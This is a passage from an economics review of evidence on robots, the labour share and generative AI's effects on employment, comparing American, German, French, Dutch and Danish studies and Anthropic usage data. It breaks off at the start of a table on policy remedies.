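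*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague, rarely tested and poorly supported by economic history. But it attributes the bias towards automation to long-standing economic incentives rather than to Turing's test, so it disagrees with Brynjolfsson more about the cause of that bias than about whether it exists.

These criticisms weaken any plan to label inventions in advance as good or bad for workers. They weaken the theory less, because the side effect in the formula can be any size and can either help or hurt workers. But they do affect the estimate, which treats every patent outside automation as technology that raises workers' productivity.

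### Would governments choose better?

A government that tries to correct the market may do worse. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the effects of technology on jobs are messy and depend on millions of business decisions that no plan can foresee.

Government support for research and industry has a mixed record. Acemoglu cites evidence that traditional research contracts from the US Defense Department have become less effective, while contracts that leave the choice of project more open have produced more successful innovations. Recent Chinese subsidies have not made firms more productive, but South Korea and Finland gained from supporting broad sectors such as heavy industry and chemicals.

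Acemoglu accepts that officials could be worse judges than the market, and he thinks companies and scientists should do the experimenting. But he argues that the government needs to know only that one field has a higher markup or a harmful side effect, both of which economists can measure, and not which invention will succeed. Another objection is that the wrong mix of research matters less than the general shortage of it. He replies that this depends on the numbers, which is why he tried to estimate them.

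The reply works well for energy, where economists have spent decades estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but less well for automation, where estimates of the side effect range from a fraction of a per cent of the technology's value to most of it. It does not cover the arguments about prestige, AGI and business culture. Acemoglu leaves these out of the estimate because it is hard to tell whether an untried line of research would do better, or whether scientists' enthusiasm for the current one is a fad.

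He also leaves open how to keep interest groups from capturing the policy. Such groups have often blocked new technology to protect their incomes, and doctors are likely to do the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected them to resist AI that lets nurses do more, and the American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners take on more of doctors' work.

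## The evidence on robots, jobs and the labour share

Acemoglu's estimate of automation's side effect relied on one study of how many jobs industrial robots destroy. Robots are only a small part of automation, but economists know more about them than about any other part, because the International Federation of Robotics has counted them by country and industry since 1993. It counts only machines that run without an operator and that a factory can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, so it excludes looms, lifts and cranes.

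### How to measure a town's exposure to robots

Nobody recorded how many robots arrived in each American town, so economists predict the number from the work people there used to do. Suppose a fifth of the workers in one town make cars and a fifth in another make furniture, while everybody else works in shops, schools and offices that have no robots. Over the next 15 years, carmakers across the country add 50 robots per thousand workers and furniture makers add 1. The car town's predicted exposure is 0.2 × 50, or 10 robots per thousand workers, and the furniture town's is 0.2. In general,

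exposure = sum over industries of (share of the area's past jobs × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

If jobs disappear faster in areas with higher exposure, after adjusting for other differences between them, robots are the likely reason.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used this design to compare 722 local labour markets across the mainland United States between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's mix of industries in 1970, long before most robots arrived. American industries may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly, such as a union pushing up car workers' wages or a recession in Detroit. So they measured each industry's robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics and where a recession in Detroit would not lead factories to buy robots.

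The estimates could still be misleading if another shock had hit the same industries on both continents. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign of this. Areas with high exposure to robots followed the same trends as others from 1970 to 1990, and the manufacturers that added the most robots were not the ones facing the fastest growth in Chinese imports. The results also hold without the car industry, which had 38 per cent of the robots. These are good checks, but the data cover only 19 industries, and areas with similar industries tend to experience the same shocks. The 722 areas therefore provide less information than 722 independent areas would.

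A bigger limitation, which better data would not remove, is that the design compares places and so misses any effect they all share. Suppose robots make cars cheaper, and the savings create one job per hundred people everywhere, but a car-making town also loses two per hundred. That town ends up with one job fewer per hundred people, and a town without car plants ends up with one more. The comparison shows a gap of two jobs per hundred people, but if the towns are the same size, their total employment has not changed.

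### American towns

Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an area with that much exposure ended up with wages 0.77 per cent lower than an area with none, and an employment rate 0.39 percentage points lower, or about six fewer jobs per robot.

Six lost jobs per robot is surprisingly many, since Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people. But only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Many of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build their model of excessive automation around this kind of lost demand, and these data are evidence that it occurs, at least locally.

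The losses were concentrated among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, and wages fell mostly in the bottom and middle of the distribution. No education group gained, and Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised that this included people with master's degrees or doctorates.

To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model in which areas trade with each other and share the profits from robots. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent, which amounts to 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 in all. They trust these figures less than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about trade and about how much money robots save. Local job losses from Chinese imports were about two and a half times as large as those from robots.

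### Seventeen countries, and Germany

Other studies have more favourable results. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered prices. Robots had no significant effect on total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

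That productivity gain is hard to reconcile with the rent-based estimates for the United States. A gain of 0.36 points a year from robots alone adds up to about 5 per cent over 14 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute a gain of only 3 per cent to all American automation over 36 years, before subtracting lost rents. Some of the gap may arise because many countries in the study installed more robots than the United States did. But if robots elsewhere raised productivity this much, the assumed cost saving of about 30 per cent from American automation may be too low.

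*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the exposure design to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and was associated with about 2 new jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning and security to other firms. Total employment did not change.

Once Dauth and colleagues allow for areas with similar industries facing similar shocks, neither the factory losses nor the service gains are statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual level. The estimate for total employment has a margin of error of two to four jobs per robot either way. It is precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the six jobs per robot in American towns, but not a smaller one.

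The studies used the same method in both countries, so the method cannot explain why the results differ. The main difference is outside the factories, where the local economy lost about four jobs per robot in the United States and gained two in Germany. Factory losses were similar, at about two jobs per robot in the United States (a third of the six lost locally) and 1.7 in Germany. Dauth and colleagues describe German displacement as about half the American figure, which fits a comparison with the American national estimate of 3.3 jobs.

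German plants mostly kept their staff when robots arrived, so local shops did not lose their customers. Workers in counties more exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their original employer, and three quarters of that effect came from people changing occupation within the same plant. Most of the lost factory jobs would otherwise have gone to young people, many of whom started in services instead.

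Labour market institutions probably explain some of this. Manufacturing job losses were about three times as large in counties with below-average union membership as in other counties. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and Dauth and colleagues warn that the counties may differ in other ways. Works councils and the cost of firing people also give German employers reasons to retrain staff.

Exports matter too. The service jobs appeared in places exposed to robots in the car industry, and Germany exports many cars. A plant that cuts its costs can win foreign customers and grow, and it then needs more accountants, cleaners and programmers. Not every country can gain jobs this way at once, because some of those customers used to buy from car plants elsewhere.

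Graetz and Michaels's finding is easier to reconcile with the American one because they compare industries. Their comparison would not capture the jobs lost at a shop that closed because the nearby factory had laid people off.

### Firms that buy robots grow, and their rivals shrink

If robots destroy jobs, the firms that buy them should shrink. Most studies find the opposite.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) follows 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of the workforce. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, and *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses Dutch tax and customs records from 2009 to 2020. *Robots and Work* covers American plants from 2010 to 2022.

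| | Jobs in adopting firms | Labour share in adopting firms | Firms without robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | +10.9% (hours) | −4.3 points | −2.5% of jobs for every 10 points of rivals' adoption |
| Spain | about +10% | −5 to −7 points (as a share of output) | −10% of jobs once robot users make half of industry sales |
| Netherlands | +4% | −5 points | fewer jobs |
| United States | +15% | not reported | fewer jobs |

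Suppose two firms make bicycles, each with 100 workers and 1,000 sales a year. One buys robots and needs a fifth fewer workers per bicycle. It cuts its price, sells 1,400 bicycles and employs 112 people. Its rival now sells 700 bicycles and employs 70 people. The robot buyer has added 12 jobs, but the industry as a whole has lost 18.

Economists call this business stealing. A researcher who made the usual comparison between the robot buyer and its rival would wrongly conclude that robots raised employment by 42 per cent, because the rival's losses inflate the gap between them.

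Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the net effect for France, where robot users' share of the industry rose by 20 percentage points. Growth at the firms using robots added 0.7 per cent to industry employment, but losses at their rivals cut it by 3.9 per cent, a net fall of 3.2 per cent. In the American plants the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Neither result measures the effect on the whole economy, because lower prices leave customers with more money to spend on other things, and other industries may hire as a result.

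Firms that buy robots also differed from other firms beforehand. In Spain they were already bigger and more productive. A firm that wins a large order may buy robots and hire people because of the order, in which case the robots did not cause the hiring. Koch and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to firms without robots that looked similar to the buyers beforehand. The problem could be large, since in their raw data early adopters grew by more than 50 per cent between 1998 and 2016 while firms that never adopted shrank by over 20 per cent. The Dutch and Spanish corrections are sensible, but they can't account for an order that nobody outside the firm knew about.

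Business stealing does not prove that there are too many robots. If the rival's bicycles sold for what they cost to make, society loses nothing when customers switch to a cheaper supplier, and it gains when workers move to a more productive firm. VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, a summary of the Spanish study, treats this movement of workers as a separate source of productivity gains. But when prices are well above costs, part of the robot's return is profit taken from the rival. That profit is a gain to the firm but not to the economy, so the firm may buy a robot whose cost exceeds its benefit to society.

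### Displacement and new work across the economy

Robots alone cannot have had a large effect on American pay, since a national fall of 0.42 per cent is small next to the changes in wages since 1980. To include every kind of automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a less direct method in their 2019 paper on new tasks. They worked out how much of the change in each industry's labour share came from shifts in wages and the cost of capital, then counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement.

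| Effect on labour demand per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | about +2.4% | about +1.5% |
| Total wages per person | about +2.5% | about +1.3% |

In the post-war decades, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement. After 1987 they made up for half, and the shortfall lowered the demand for labour by about 10 per cent over 30 years. But most of the slowdown in wage growth comes from productivity, which added 0.9 percentage points a year less than before. The worsening balance between displacement and new tasks took away a little over 0.3 points. One would expect this if automation had become more so-so, though productivity growth can slow for many other reasons.

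The method counts any fall in an industry's labour share that remains after the adjustments as displacement, so firms that raise their prices and keep the profit look like firms that have automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this weakness by showing that displacement was greater in industries with more robots and more routine jobs.

Their 2022 study of wages tests the rival causes more directly. It attributes 50 to 70 per cent of changes in the American wage structure to automation, a smaller part to offshoring, and little to higher markups or weaker unions. These results describe the relative pay of 500 groups, so they do not show what automation did to the average wage.

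In a 2024 paper, David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues looked for new tasks directly by comparing versions of the US Census Bureau's list of job titles, which is updated every decade. They found that about 60 per cent of people employed in 2018 worked in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has shifted towards well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

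They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled what workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation. Automation reduced demand for the occupations it affected, and this effect was stronger after 1980, but the benefit from augmentation did not grow.

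This evidence supports the 2019 account with entirely different data, so it deserves some weight. However, a new job title is only a rough sign of a new task, because a census clerk can record a new name for work that people already did. Korinek and Suh's objection to "prompt engineering" therefore applies to many entries on the list.

### Why the labour share fell

The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that workers received 53.8 per cent of the income of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was mostly above 60 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. Automation is one of several possible explanations, each of which would produce somewhat different patterns in the data.

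**Cheaper capital goods.** In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued that falling prices for computers and machinery explain about half of the worldwide decline in the labour share. Firms buy more machines when prices fall, even if the machines can't replace workers in any new tasks. This lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Most estimates put it below 1, in which case cheaper machines raise the labour share. Automation lowers the labour share in both cases.

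**Large, highly profitable firms.** In a 2020 paper, Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found that the typical American firm's labour share had not fallen much. Instead, sales had moved towards "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller part of their income in wages. If they are right, the overall labour share should have fallen because firms with already low labour shares grew, whereas if automation is the cause, large firms' own labour shares should fall.

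Automation and the superstar story are easy to confuse. If one giant firm produces a fifth of the output in an industry of 100 firms, and automation cuts its labour share from 60 per cent to 50, the industry's labour share falls by 2 points. The average across firms falls by only 0.1 points, because the giant is one firm in 100. Standard breakdowns would attribute the other 1.9 points to the link between firm size and low labour shares, which looks like the superstar story.

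A similar pattern appeared in French manufacturing between 2010 and 2015, when the labour share fell by 0.93 points although it rose by 2.37 points in the average firm. The link between firm size and low labour shares more than accounts for the fall, as in Autor and colleagues' American data. But Acemoglu and colleagues traced about 80 per cent of that link to firms with robots. These firms were large from the start, and their labour shares were initially no lower than other firms' but fell as they grew. This is strong evidence that automation can produce the superstar pattern, at least in manufacturing. It is weaker evidence for retail or software, where there are few robots.

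The two explanations may also reinforce each other. According to *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (2019), robots help large European manufacturers pull ahead, and income shifts from wages to profits.

When firms raise their markups over cost, workers' share of income falls even if production does not change. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that average American markups had risen from 21 per cent of cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Critics think much of this rise disappears if marketing and management count as costs.

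Prices help to separate automation from rising markups as causes of the fall in the labour share. Higher markups raise prices, while automation normally lowers them, and French exporters that bought robots cut theirs. Capital's share of income provides another test. It should rise with automation, which increases payments to the owners of machines. Simcha Barkai found that in the United States, the share paid for the use of capital had fallen along with the labour share, while pure profit had grown. That favours markups as the explanation, unless the "profit" is really a return on software, brands and know-how that the statistics omit.

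Trade can also lower the labour share, because firms can move labour-intensive work abroad and keep the capital-intensive part at home. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that American industries more exposed to imports had larger falls in the labour share. Comparing industries helps separate this effect from that of robots. The American manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports, yet Acemoglu and Restrepo still find that each extra robot per thousand workers went with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an industry's labour share. Output also grew in the heavy adopters, whereas industries that lose out to imports usually shrink.

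Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that American workers have lost bargaining power to employers, who now keep more of the same income. If that were the only change, firms would use the same methods as before and output per worker would not change. But French firms that bought robots produced about 10 per cent more per hour, while hourly pay barely moved. Weak bargaining may still explain some of that gap, because a stronger union might have won workers more of the gain.

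Part of the measured decline in the labour share may not be real. Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of it to how statisticians estimate the share of self-employed people's income that is pay for work. Changes in tax law also encouraged some American business owners to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. This lowers the measured labour share even though the same person gets the money.

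Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attribute the decline in the American labour share to a change in accounting rules. National accounts now treat spending on software and research as investment, which adds to measured income and assigns all of the addition to capital. Under the old rules, they find, the labour share has no downward trend. The rules do matter, but this doesn't rule out automation as a cause of the decline. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with software, the new rules count the payment for that software as capital income, so the resulting fall in the labour share reflects the displacement of the clerks.

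Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield pointed out in a 2022 survey that the published estimates of how much each cause contributed to the decline in the labour share add up to far more than the whole decline. Many of these estimates probably cover the same events. A large firm that automates, undercuts its rivals and then widens its margin fits at least three of these explanations.

### Losing a job and losing welfare

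Studies that follow individuals find smaller average losses than studies of places, but the effects differ between workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen tracked 333,000 Dutch workers and found that when a firm adopted robots, pay fell by 5.4 per cent for workers doing tasks that robots could take over and rose by 3.4 per cent for their colleagues. Comparing each worker's pay only with that worker's own earlier pay reduced the changes to −1 and +1.5 per cent. Much of the original gap existed because firms that buy robots already employed people with higher earning power in the jobs that robots can't do.

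In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that factory workers in industries more exposed to robots earned about as much over the next 20 years as other factory workers. Those who stayed with their employer gained, while those who had to leave lost. Machine operators did worst. Over the two decades, an operator in a heavily exposed industry (at the 75th percentile) earned less than one in a lightly exposed industry (at the 25th) by about 41 per cent of one year's pay, or roughly 2 per cent of total earnings over the period.

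Robots have harmed identifiable groups of workers in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and the harm seems largest where people lose their jobs instead of moving to new ones. Finland may be an exception. Hirvonen and colleagues found in 2022 that investment in advanced equipment there, including robots, did not hurt low-skilled workers. Few of these studies address whether society as a whole is worse off. They measure jobs and wages because governments record them, but welfare also depends on how much customers save, what the machines cost, who receives the profits and how people value the time they no longer spend at work.

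In German counties with more robots, fewer young people found factory jobs, and more went to university and into less routine work. Dauth and colleagues cannot say whether these young people ended up better or worse off, but think they may have gained in the long run.

The national estimate for the United States comes closest to a full account of gains and losses. One more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42 per cent and employment by about half a per cent, so workers' total income falls by about 0.9 per cent. In the same model, income from capital rises by 1.87 per cent. Workers receive about two thirds of all income, so their loss and the capital owners' gain roughly cancel. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore determine whether total income rises or falls. One of these assumptions is the cost saving from each robot, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set at 30 per cent based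 on a consulting firm's report.

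## The evidence on artificial intelligence

Robots are easy to count, and factories usually install them to take over workers' tasks. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text and computer code on request, is harder to classify because it can do a task for a worker or help the worker do it. One accountant may have it write a whole report, while another uses it to find mistakes in a report and learns something in the process. Economists therefore need to know how people use AI as well as how many use it.

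### Handing over work or getting help with it

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its Economic Index uses Claude to sort samples of anonymised conversations by how the user worked with the model, based on its answers to set questions about each transcript. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, such as translating a document, or only sends back corrections, such as a request for a more casual email. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check something.

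The table shows the split on Claude.ai, the service for general users, as reported in the January 2026 edition of the index by Anthropic (2026). A few conversations fit neither group.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Of which handed over whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Half of the swing towards automation had reversed by November. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that augmentation had risen slightly again by February 2026.

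Companies that build Claude into their own software use it differently. Anthropic reported at the time that 77 per cent of this business traffic followed automation patterns in August 2025. By February 2026 the automation share had fallen sharply. The fall is surprising because programmers were moving work out of the chat service and into Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming jobs with little supervision. The way tasks are counted may explain part of the fall, since Claude Code splits one job into many small requests and Anthropic labels each as a separate task.

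The June edition gives no overall split. Anthropic (2026) instead rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office tools. The typical chat user went through 13 rounds of messages to produce a blog post, while the typical Claude Code user wrote one instruction. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. Tools like Claude Code are growing fast, so the trend over 2025 and 2026 is probably towards automation, even though the chat figures barely show it.

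These categories describe how people work with Claude, not how that work affects jobs. If a shopkeeper who would never have hired a translator asks Claude to translate a sign, the index counts automation. A translator who works through a contract with Claude line by line and finishes in half the time counts as augmentation, although the agency may then need fewer translators. Only about 46 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 concerned work, and the rest were personal or coursework. The figures also cover only one company's customers, and about a third of their chats involve programming and similar tasks.

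### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, a payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compare employment in each group before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

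Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15 per cent in the July 2025 data. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, against 6 per cent overall.

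Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fell behind hiring elsewhere, but those already employed did not lose their jobs. Their rate of leaving fell at least as much as in other occupations. Base pay hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's index to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to help them work (augmentation). One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10 per cent lower employment of young workers. More augmentation was associated with no such fall, and with a gain of about 2 per cent for workers in their forties. This is the most direct evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, although it shares the weaknesses of the index.

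Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. But this comparison may remove some of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

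Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed, and then lost 30. A correction after the boom should have stopped at the old level, but the gap fell to 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

The most worrying check compares the ADP records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP records and 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms and exposed occupations. Entry-level hiring in these occupations has probably weakened, but the 19 per cent figure applies to ADP's clients and may be too high for the country as a whole.

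### Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In 2023 and 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, journalists, teachers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many employers, but not all, encouraged staff to use chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare similar workers under different policies.

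"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations it studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but little of that gain reached their pay.

The Danish design isolates the effect of AI better than the American one because it uses actual adoption instead of a guess at which jobs AI could affect. But its surveys reached people who already had jobs, whereas the American gap comes from people whom firms never hired. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before most firms had tools that could finish a long task alone. Both findings can be true, but we can infer little from either about the AI that firms were buying in late 2026.

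### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and compares it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

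The shortfall depends on the assumed trend. If growth in white-collar work had slowed by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason, there would be no shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as possible reasons. Their evidence on job advertisements points more specifically to AI, though the effect is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it was almost unchanged.

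The figures from layoff announcements are more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports a November total of 75,321, up 71 per cent on October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21 per cent of the total and 160 per cent more than a year earlier.

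These counts are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, and no technology spreads that much in a month. Employers choose what reason to give for job cuts, and "we are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". The announcements also describe plans. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut a fifth or more of its supply chain staff through automation by 2030, and nobody yet knows how many of those jobs machines will take over.

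The AI-attributed cuts are also small, at about 13,000 a month in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that total announced cuts from January to November were 41 per cent lower than a year earlier, so AI's share rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons.

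The counts can also miss real effects, because a firm that stops hiring makes no announcement. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This agrees with the payroll data, though the companies are Anthropic's customers, and managers may credit AI with savings they would have made anyway.

Several other things could have slowed hiring:

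- **Interest rates** rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are mostly not the ones exposed to AI, and adjusting for rates leaves the gap between young workers unchanged.
- **Remote work** may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it explains much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.
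- **Tax rules** stopped firms from deducting software development costs at once from 2022, which made programmers more expensive. The gap for young workers barely changes without technology firms or computer occupations.
- **Few people are changing jobs.** Firms have been hiring little and dismissing little in most occupations, which hurts whoever is just starting out.

The whole labour market has also weakened lately. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment was only 4 per cent, however, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement.

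### Is AI so-so automation?

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, a gain small enough to make AI a so-so technology. Total factor productivity is the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces.

In the calculation, work exposed to AI makes up about 20 per cent of the economy, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that work within the decade, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27 per cent, or about 14.4 per cent of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

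The logic is sound for small changes, but the estimates are out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of what it cost to install computer vision, and the 27 per cent from early experiments with writers and customer service staff. If all the exposed work became profitable to automate and the saving stayed the same, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. Anthropic found that by February 2026 about 49 per cent of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, which means at least 12 per cent of tasks. Appearing in a sample of conversations is a much weaker test than being profitable to automate across the economy, but 4.6 per cent of tasks now looks low as a ten-year figure.

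Costs have changed most. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

AI models have become cheap and capable, but final output has not yet risen to match. The clearest measurements come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. But a 2026 study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, summarised by MIT's business school that September, found that AI raised coding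 activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

The task model can account for the difference. Besides coding, a release needs people to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If coding activity rises to 2.8 times its previous level and everything else stays the same, the formula from the worked example gives 30 per cent more releases when coding is about a quarter of the work.

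Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same limit inside a company that uses AI heavily. By August, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code and closed more sales per person. But even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The company also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff.

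AI is therefore an odd case of so-so automation. It can save an enormous amount on the automated step but only a modest amount on the finished product, because people still have to check the work. This hurts beginners, who used to do the automated step, and helps experienced staff, whose judgement is now the bottleneck. The pattern may not last, because cheaper and more reliable models will also do more of the checking.

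### What falling costs do to each argument

In the warehouse example of worker rents, a machine was wasteful only if it cost more than 14 dollars an hour, the worker's next best pay, but less than the 20-dollar wage. Suppose an office clerk has the same wage and next best pay. If software that does an hour of the clerk's work costs 20 dollars now, and its price falls by a factor of 13 each year, it will cost less than 14 dollars in about seven weeks. After a year it will cost about 1.50 dollars, and society will gain more than 12 dollars an hour from replacing the clerk.

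Cheaper AI makes a given layoff less likely to be wasteful, but the clerk still loses 6 dollars an hour, because the wage gap does not depend on the price of computing. Cheaper AI also makes taxes less likely to be the reason for a layoff. If a machine costs far less than a worker even before tax, the firm would have bought it under any tax system.

Some wasteful automation persists for two reasons. First, the hourly cost of AI includes the people who check its output, and their time is not getting 13 times cheaper. If checking costs 15 dollars an hour, replacing the clerk is wasteful however cheap the model becomes. Second, new models keep making new tasks possible, often at a high price at first, so some tasks are always in the wasteful range even if none stays there long.

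Falling costs strengthen other arguments that firms automate too much. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where layoffs at one firm cost its rivals customers, cheaper AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them collectively. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation also gets stronger if cheaper AI displaces workers faster. Evidence that AI is cheap is therefore not enough to tell whether there is too much of it.

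No study yet measures whether firms use more AI than is best for society. Such a study would need to measure, for the same jobs, what the AI costs including the checking, how much of the saving came at the expense of other firms' sales, and what the people who were never hired are doing instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that fewer 23-year-olds work as junior programmers, but they cannot tell whether those who weren't hired are doing something nearly as valuable, which determines whether not hiring them was a waste.

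## Which policies would correct excessive automation

A policy against excessive automation works best when it changes the firm's decision to automate. In the warehouse example, the firm pays 20 dollars an hour for a worker who could produce 14 dollars' worth elsewhere, and it gains 3 dollars by buying a robot that costs 17. If the government takes half of all profits, the firm still buys the robot because it still gains 1.50. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove in their model of lost customers that a proportional tax on profits leaves the most profitable choice unchanged, because it shrinks the gain from every choice by the same fraction. Equal payments to everybody also fail, because they raise a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates.

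A charge of 6 dollars for each hour of such a worker's labor that a robot replaces would lead the firm to automate only when the robot costs less than 14 dollars, which is when society gains too. A 6-dollar subsidy for employing the worker would have the same effect on that choice, and would also encourage the firm to create more high-rent jobs, of which there are too few to begin with.

### Matching remedies to failures

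| Why firms automate too much | Most direct remedy | A policy that misses |
|---|---|---|
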